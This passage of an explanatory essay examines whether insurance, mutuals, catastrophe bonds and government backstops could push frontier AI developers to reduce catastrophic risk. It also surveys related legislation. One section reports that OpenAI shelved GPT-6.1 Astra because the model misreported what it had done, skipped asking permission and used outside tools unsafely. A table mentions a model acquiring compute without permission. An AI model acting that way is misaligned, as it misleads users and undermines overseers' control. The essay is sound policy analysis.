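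That gives the insurer real influence, but mostly over risks that aren't catastrophic. Trout says developers need insurance to sell to large companies, but these policies are ordinary ones, which exclude many catastrophes. An insurer that sells one has much more reason to check whether a chatbot defames people than whether the model could help someone attack a power grid. Customers would push developers to reduce catastrophic risks only if they demanded cover for harm to strangers, which they have little reason to care about.

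Insurers can also refuse to cover a company. According to Trout, major construction projects and commercial aviation stopped when insurers pulled back from terrorism cover after 2001, because bank loans often require such cover. The government then introduced subsidised insurance.

Frontier developers seem less vulnerable to insurers' refusals. Trout says OpenAI and Anthropic already can't buy enough insurance, and they have kept releasing models. A bank that lends money for a data centre will probably want the building insured, but that policy needn't depend on which models run inside it. If refusals began to stop AI companies from operating, the government might rescue them as it rescued builders and airlines.

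Directors and investors might care about an insurer's opinion even when the money is small. If a developer's quote rose from $100 million to $200 million, its directors would learn that an outsider with money at stake thought the company had become much more dangerous. Trout thinks companies need such warnings because managers who answer to investors every quarter easily neglect rare disasters. Insurers have to plan further ahead. European rules, for instance, require them to hold enough capital to cover foreseeable losses in all but the worst year in 200.

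This is the most promising of the three ideas, but it depends on the developer asking for a quote. Trout points out that overconfident people tend to buy too little insurance, and that the developer most willing to race ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. So the companies that most need an insurer's assessment of their risk are the least likely to seek one. Lawyers might also discourage asking for a quote, since a written warning from an insurer could help someone who later sued the company for ignoring it.

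### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers sometimes accept large costs for safety without any insurer asking them to. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*). The company had planned to add it to ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, in October.

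In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) describes OpenAI's decision as a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without human help, but worse than its predecessor at being honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and at asking permission before going ahead with tasks. It sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

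*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) calls the decision a delay, but *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (IANS, 2026) notes that OpenAI hadn't said when, or whether, the model could meet its requirements. OpenAI released a different model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers may have waited only about a month longer than planned for an upgrade.

There is no sign that an insurer influenced the decision. If a month's delay costs OpenAI close to the $68 million in the Anthropic example, the company gave up more than twice the largest discount in the table.

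However, customers would have noticed the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra. Few companies want to pay for an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. As with Trout's example of power tools, competition already gives the developer a reason to fix such faults. Trout expects developers to put much less effort into preventing rare disasters, since customers can't easily see whether they are doing so.

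As evidence, Trout cites press reports that leading developers had rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or run them only after releasing the model. He also mentions that OpenAI disbanded its team for controlling future superhuman AI. In a survey he cites, 70% of machine learning experts said AI safety research should get more priority.

All of that was before the summer of 2026. Since the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI has paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. The break-in wasn't the only reason for caution. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. By November, stricter requirements were slowing OpenAI's releases, according to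 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Anthropic has delayed training its next model and asked for mandatory checks on AI, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*

These pauses suggest more strongly than the shelved model does that developers will act to protect strangers without an insurer's encouragement. But they came after embarrassing accidents and under heavy public pressure. Beaumont notes that OpenAI announced its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. American nuclear operators also took safety much more seriously after Three Mile Island. Ideally, an insurer would get developers to act before an accident on that scale.

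OpenAI says that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). It wants all leading developers to follow the same rules. A discount wouldn't solve this problem, because it would be worth only a few hours' revenue to the careful developer while its competitors caught up. An insurer that covered all the leading developers could do more by requiring the same measure from each of them, as Atkinson did with sprinklers in the factory mutuals. But mill owners who refused sprinklers risked losing cheap insurance they wanted to keep, while a developer that disliked the insurer's conditions could, for now, go without cover.

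## Would compulsory insurance or a mutual owned by AI developers work better?

A law could require AI developers to carry insurance. Massachusetts introduced such a rule for drivers in 1927, and every American state except New Hampshire now makes them carry liability insurance. Nuclear operators have to buy as much as insurers will sell. A similar rule for frontier AI would force even an overconfident developer to ask an insurer for a quote.

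Trout, whose employer sells AI cover, wants such a rule but expects a badly designed one to achieve almost nothing. He compares two designs:

| | The mandate he expects to fail | The mandate he proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and many businesses that use AI | The few developers at the frontier |
| Harms covered | A wide range, including small and frequent accidents | Specific catastrophic risks |
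| Policy limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers can write many | Insurers can't exclude weapons of mass destruction, failures of critical infrastructure or harm from large numbers of AI agents |
| Who may insure | Anyone, including the developer's own captive | Only insurers with a high financial rating, and no captives |

Trout expects plenty of insurers to offer cover under the broad mandate. They would want customers and claims data, so they would keep prices low, do little modelling and wait for claims. They would exclude catastrophes if the law let them. Otherwise, catastrophes would be a small part of a general policy, and someone in the industry told Trout that an insurer might at best set up a working group to study them. The largest companies, such as Google and Microsoft, would insure through their captives, so no outsider would examine them.

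The narrow mandate has the opposite problem, because Trout doubts anyone would sell a $2 billion policy. He wants to use that shortage to get a specialist insurer started. The government would encourage the developers to form a mutual. If they refused, it would create a joint underwriting association, which makes ordinary insurers cover a risk together. Trout expects the association to charge more than a mutual would, because a mutual returns its surplus to its members.

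Either insurer would probably have a monopoly, so it could pay for safety research without losing customers to a rival. It also wouldn't have to worry that developers would stop buying insurance once they were safer.

The price would still be a weak incentive. If the premium is 10% of the limit, a $2 billion policy costs $200 million a year. A 30% discount would save $60 million, about what Anthropic took in every 16 hours in the first half of 2026. In the previous section's example of a possible $100 billion disaster, $2 billion of cover increases the developer's annual saving from a safety measure by only $1 million, from $10 million to $11 million, while the public gains $50 million.

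So the mandate would work mainly through the insurer's power to refuse coverage. A developer that failed its inspection couldn't legally operate, which is a far stronger threat than Atkinson could make when he told mill owners to install sprinklers. But it may be too strong to use. Trout himself says that stopping AI development because nobody will insure it would be a pyrrhic victory, and a government would probably find a way to keep its leading AI company open.

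### What the developer would be liable for

Compulsory liability insurance does little if victims can't win their cases. In his 2024 paper, Trout therefore proposes special liability rules for "critical AI occurrences", which are events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might define them by the size of the damage, the kind of technical failure or the type of threat, such as a biological weapon.

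For these events, a developer's liability would be:

- strict, so victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness
- exclusive, so they could sue only the developer and not, for example, the business that was using the model
- capped at a fixed sum

All three features come from the nuclear scheme. Trout doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make a developer any more careful. But somebody has to pay the claims up to that cap. If the developer could pay $20 billion and its insurer another $2 billion, victims of a $200 billion disaster would still be $178 billion short. Trout looks to the government to cover losses that private insurers can't.

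Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in the magazine Noema that courts should award punitive damages, which are damages beyond the victim's loss, when a developer nearly causes a catastrophe. A disaster big enough to bankrupt the developer, or to stop the courts from working, wouldn't lead to full payment under any rule. Weil also argues that current law holds a developer liable only if it skipped a well-established precaution that the victim can prove would have prevented the harm.

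In a made-up example, a developer's practices create a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer can pay only $20 billion, so its own expected loss is $2 million. Near misses from the same practices are more common, at one in a hundred years. The right award for each is then:

Damages = expected harm per year ÷ chance of a near miss per year = $100 million ÷ 0.01 = $10 billion

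The developer could pay that amount, and its expected cost would then match the harm. In principle this works even for human extinction, if a court is willing to put a value on it.

But the court would have to estimate both probabilities, and earlier sections showed how little anyone knows about either. A developer that might owe $10 billion for a near miss would also have a strong reason to keep it secret. And the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensatory damages, so a near miss that did $5 million of damage would usually support at most about $45 million in punitive damages.

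These awards would also be hard to insure, because California and New York generally don't let insurers pay punitive damages. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that limiting or banning punitive damages would make AI liability easier to insure, but Weil wants to expand them.

### Insurers or hired verifiers

Weil also wrote the LawAI essay against letting developers choose their own auditors. It criticises proposals for independent verification organisations, private bodies that a government would license to certify AI companies. The government would decide what outcomes it wants, and competing verifiers would write the detailed tests. Some versions of the proposal would also protect certified developers from lawsuits.

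The law professor Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Freedman argue for verifiers in *Private Governance*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. They think private bodies can update technical rules much faster than a legislature, and that competition could raise standards. The non-profit Fathom has turned the idea into model legislation.

Weil thinks competition would lower standards, because developers would look for the most lenient verifier. A shield from lawsuits makes this worse, since it rewards a developer only for the precautions that earn the certificate. He would instead require liability insurance and let the insurer set the safety rules in its contract. The government would set the minimum cover and check that the insurer could pay. A policy would cover everything a developer did for a year, but a new frontier training run or the publication of a model's weights would lead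 to a fresh assessment.

Supporters of verifiers often cite Underwriters Laboratories, which manufacturers pay to test their products. Weil replies that it built its reputation while it answered to fire insurers, who lost money when it was wrong. Manufacturers can safely pay for the tests now because people who buy a toaster want an honest label, since they are the ones it might burn. Customers have less reason to care whether an AI model might attack a stranger's computers.

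CSIS, whose report Fathom sponsored, defends the verifiers. It notes that state bills would ban their staff from owning shares in the companies they examine, and that an insurer relying on a certificate would still risk its own money. The second point is stronger, because a verifier whose staff own no shares in a developer still wants the developer's business.

Weil's insurer has a similar weakness where the losses are largest. He concedes that because it can't lose more than its capital, it has no more at stake in an extreme disaster than a paid auditor. He would make insurers publish their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and keep some direct government oversight. He also suggests that insurers could hire outside evaluators. An insurer that chose and paid the verifier would combine the two schemes.

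### A mutual with five members

In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) propose that frontier developers insure one another through a mutual, which would also enforce safety standards, review members' accidents and pool safety research. All three work for AIUC, which might hope for a role in the mutual.

An insurer gains more from a customer's safety measure, such as Lojack, when it also protects the insurer's other customers. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Trout gives the example of a fireproof house on a street where one insurer covers all the neighbours. A mutual of AI developers would likewise gain when one member's discovery made all their models safer. Trout also expects members to lend the mutual engineers, since most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them.

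The factory mutuals worked in a similar way, but they had many members. This made-up comparison uses the average loss from their records for buildings without sprinklers, and assumes that the risks are independent:

| | 1,000 mills | Five AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a loss per member per year | 1% | 1% |
| Size of a loss | $17,613 | $2 billion |
| Expected losses per year | $176,130 | $100 million |
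| Yearly premium per member, before expenses | $176 | $20 million |
| Losses in a bad year | $352,260 (20 fires) | $2 billion (one accident) |
| Years of premiums needed to pay for it | 2 | 20 |

After a terrible year, each mill owner would owe another $176. The real mutuals had some much larger losses, such as the $569,000 fire at the Flint Mill, but they shared big risks among several companies.

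The AI mutual has about a 40% chance of an accident in its first ten years. If one happened after three years, the fund would hold $300 million. Charging members ten times their annual premium after a disaster, as the nuclear operators' mutual can, would raise another $1 billion, but the fund would still be $700 million short.

The largest developers could solve this by paying in advance. Five contributions of $400 million each would fund a $2 billion policy from the first day, and Anthropic took in $400 million in four or five days. A smaller developer might not be able to afford that. Covering a $20 billion disaster would require ten times as much money, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* doesn't expect ordinary insurers and reinsurers to supply most of it.

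Pooling also helps less when the members' risks are linked, as the break-ins of 2026 suggest they are. If one flaw caused accidents at three companies, the other two members would have to pay for all the accidents.

An AI mutual might find it harder to discipline its members than to raise money. Atkinson could do without a stubborn mill owner because he had plenty of others. An AI mutual that expelled a member would lose perhaps a fifth of its premiums and, if insurance were compulsory, shut down one of its remaining owners' main competitors. The expelled company would surely accuse them of expelling it for that reason. Members would also have to show their security and unreleased models to inspectors who answered to their rivals. Nuclear operators had less to fear from their fellow members, since most of them sold electricity in separate areas.

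Competitors sometimes form mutuals. On the Oxford Law Blogs (2025), Ben Gil Friedman points out that large American law firms do so even though they compete fiercely for clients and could buy ordinary insurance. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), he proposes that when one AI developer can't pay in full for a catastrophe, the others must pay the rest. He thinks developers would form a mutual under such a law.

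Suppose a developer causes $50 billion of harm and can pay only $20 billion. Its four rivals would split the remaining $30 billion and owe $7.5 billion each, so they would all want to know how it tests its models. They would owe the same amount however careful they had been, which is unfair but gives them a strong reason to police one another. The rule therefore works only if they have some power to stop a reckless rival.

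Antitrust law may limit that power. Lawfare, a legal news site, describes developers' fears that cooperating on safety would prompt an investigation by the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission. According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), Anthropic has asked regulators to explain what cooperation they would allow. American insurers have a partial exemption from antitrust law, but it doesn't cover boycotts. Sharing claims data would probably be legal, but an agreement that one member must hold back a model while the others keep selling theirs might not be.

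A broader exemption is also unlikely to be popular. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) quotes Senator Josh Hawley's objection that AI companies wanted an exemption "as a reward" for the danger they had created.

### How a catastrophe bond would pay

Investors could supply some of the money that insurers won't. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, by Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil (2026), proposes catastrophe bonds for AI, modelled on those that insurers use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Reti runs a start-up that measures AI risk, according to his profile at AI Frontiers, so he could profit from such a market.

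In a simple example, investors put $400 million into a company that exists only to hold the money in safe assets. An AI developer pays the investors 12% a year, or $48 million. If no catastrophe meets the conditions in the contract before the bond ends, the investors also get their $400 million back. If one does, the company releases some or all of the money to pay for it, and the investors lose that amount. Payment to the victims doesn't depend on whether an insurer is solvent, because the money is already set aside.

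Those conditions, called the trigger, can take several forms:

| Trigger | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A court orders the developer to pay damages | Pays for losses the developer really owes | May take years |
| A measurable event, such as a model gaining access to a set amount of computing power without permission | Pays quickly | The event may do no harm, or the harm may come from a different event |
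| Total AI losses across the industry pass a set amount | Avoids arguments about which developer was at fault | A careful developer's bond can pay out because of a careless one |

Reti and Weil suggest combining them, so that a measurable event moves the money into a locked account and a court later decides who gets it. They would also base each developer's interest rate partly on an independent safety index, which would work like a premium discount.

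Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% a year and add 8 to 12 percentage points for uncertainty, so developers would pay 10% to 14% of the cover each year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would provide about $350 million to $500 million of cover. Even $500 million is only a third of Anthropic's copyright settlement. Reti and Weil hope the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion.

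That may be optimistic. According to figures in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover. A hurricane doesn't usually move the stock market, but an AI disaster probably would, so investors would lose money on the bond just as their technology shares fell. Investors also know much less about a developer's models than the developer does. Reti and Weil say that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, this could show that the danger was greater than developers admit. Investors might equally have stayed away because they didn't know how to judge the danger.

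### The government as last insurer

CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop for the largest AI losses, modelled on the nuclear scheme. Developers and their insurers would pay first, then the industry as a whole, then the government. The work would proceed in stages, starting with a national database of AI incidents, because CSIS argues that a backstop designed without loss data would be "authorized in the dark".

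It suggests about $500 million for the first layer and tens of billions for the second, citing *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. But that report gives roughly those amounts for nuclear plants, and its diagram for AI is only an illustration.

CSIS also wants the law to define in advance what counts as an AI catastrophe and who decides. It uses the drug company Merck as an example of what can happen otherwise. Merck and its insurers spent years arguing over whether the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack was an act of war, which Merck's policies excluded. The dispute, over about $1.4 billion, ended in a settlement in January 2024, one day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear it.

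A government backstop would weaken the industry's incentive to reduce risk, even if it never paid out. CSIS overlooks this when it says the backstop will cost nothing if private insurers can cope, because it will never pay anything. Taxpayers also carry the risk in years when nothing goes wrong. Suppose a developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $50 billion of harm, and the industry pays the first $15 billion and the government pays the rest. A measure that halves the chance prevents $25 million of expected harm a year, but it saves the industry only $7.5 million and the government saves the other $17.5 million.

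The government could charge for its backstop. A fee equal to its expected loss would be $35 million a year, and halving the fee for developers that adopted the measure would restore the incentive to adopt it. But then the government would have to price the risk, which insurers were supposed to do. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also suggests that the government demand security measures and transparency in return for the backstop. That seems more practical, though the scheme would then be mostly ordinary regulation.

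Even if the government promised nothing, the problem would remain, because companies may still expect a rescue. A backstop can at least settle in advance who would pay for an accident, and get victims their money sooner.

### Would the prices be guesses?

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers can tell a careful AI developer from a careless one. Trout largely accepts this, but replies that a government agency would struggle too. Weil notes that insurers covered satellite launches before they had any record of launch losses. Insurers charge more when they can't judge a risk, so a developer could lower its premium by disclosing more to them. This is a persuasive argument that insurance would give developers a reason to be open, but it doesn't show that the developer with the lower premium is safer.

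Every year, the US Treasury invents a terrorist attack in detail, and almost all insurers in the market have to estimate what they would pay. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) describe this exercise, which supports the federal terrorism insurance programme. The 2026 scenario combines a hijacked cargo plane that destroys data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a cloud provider. The estimate for an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, was more than $240 billion. The whole programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year to run, and Carpenter and colleagues want a version for AI.

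The exercise would be cheap and useful, particularly for finding policies that unintentionally cover AI catastrophes. But it would estimate only the size of a loss, and an insurer also needs to know its probability.

### Lobbying and regulation

Insurers can also reduce claims by lobbying for weaker liability laws. Trout cites a study of the major American reforms of the 1970s and 1980s that found surprisingly little sign that insurers had influenced them. He also notes that courts tend to award more against defendants with insurance. This is reassuring about ordinary insurers, but some of the world's richest companies would own an AI mutual. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has already backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would free frontier developers from liability for causing the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. Anthropic backed a rival bill.

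A related fear is that politicians will treat insurance as a substitute for regulation. Trout replies that insurers sometimes develop a safety measure and then lobby the government to require it, as they did with airbags. Trout also argues that private rules work better when companies expect the government to step in if those rules fail. However, Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks think existing liability laws would work better than new rules. Marcus supports liability but objects to using it as a substitute for regulation.

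Existing law is a poor basis for that position, because courts haven't settled whether developers or users are responsible when a model causes harm. Liability is also no help in a disaster that kills everyone. Like Trout, Weil expects precautions against smaller losses to make the worst disasters less likely too. This is plausible for accidents like the Hugging Face break-in, but less plausible for a danger that isn't preceded by smaller warnings. Weil, too, wants public oversight for that kind of danger.

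### What legislators have done

The main American measures of 2026 deal with verifiers, liability and antitrust, and none of those described by CSIS, LawAI and Fortune would make a developer buy insurance:

| Measure | What it does or would do | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut Public Act 26-100 | Lets the state license up to five verifiers from July 2027, and gives their certificates weight in court | Law, signed in June 2026 |
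| FRONTIER Act, US House | Requires the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers | Introduced in July 2026 |
| Ohio House Bill 628 | Makes courts presume that a verified company isn't liable for the risks the verifier checked | In committee in August 2026 |
| California SB 813 | Shields certified developers from some lawsuits | Failed in 2026 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Removes developers' liability for some catastrophes | Before the legislature in April 2026 |
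| US Senate Bill 5105 | Clarifies how antitrust law applies to sharing information about frontier AI risks | Sent to the Judiciary Committee in July 2026 |

Policy Soup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026) gives the status of the Senate bill. If the bill passed, it might make a mutual easier to run, though sharing information about risks is only part of what a mutual would do.

A Fortune article (2026) supporting the FRONTIER Act argues that verifiers would give insurers a trustworthy basis for judging catastrophic risks, so a market could form without a mandate. Insurers would then have the information they lack, but developers would still have little interest in buying insurance. A law like the Illinois bill would reduce their interest further, because they don't need insurance against claims that the law forbids.

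Europe has also moved away from special liability rules. The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025, although a separate law now treats software as a product. China's guidelines of March 2026 call for a national reserve to support insurance in AI and other priority industries, but their purpose is to speed up the use of AI.

Weil thinks Congress could add compulsory insurance to the FRONTIER Act with a single amendment. The drafting may be that easy, but Congress would still have to decide how much cover to require. If it required more than a few hundred million dollars, developers would need a policy that no insurer yet sells.
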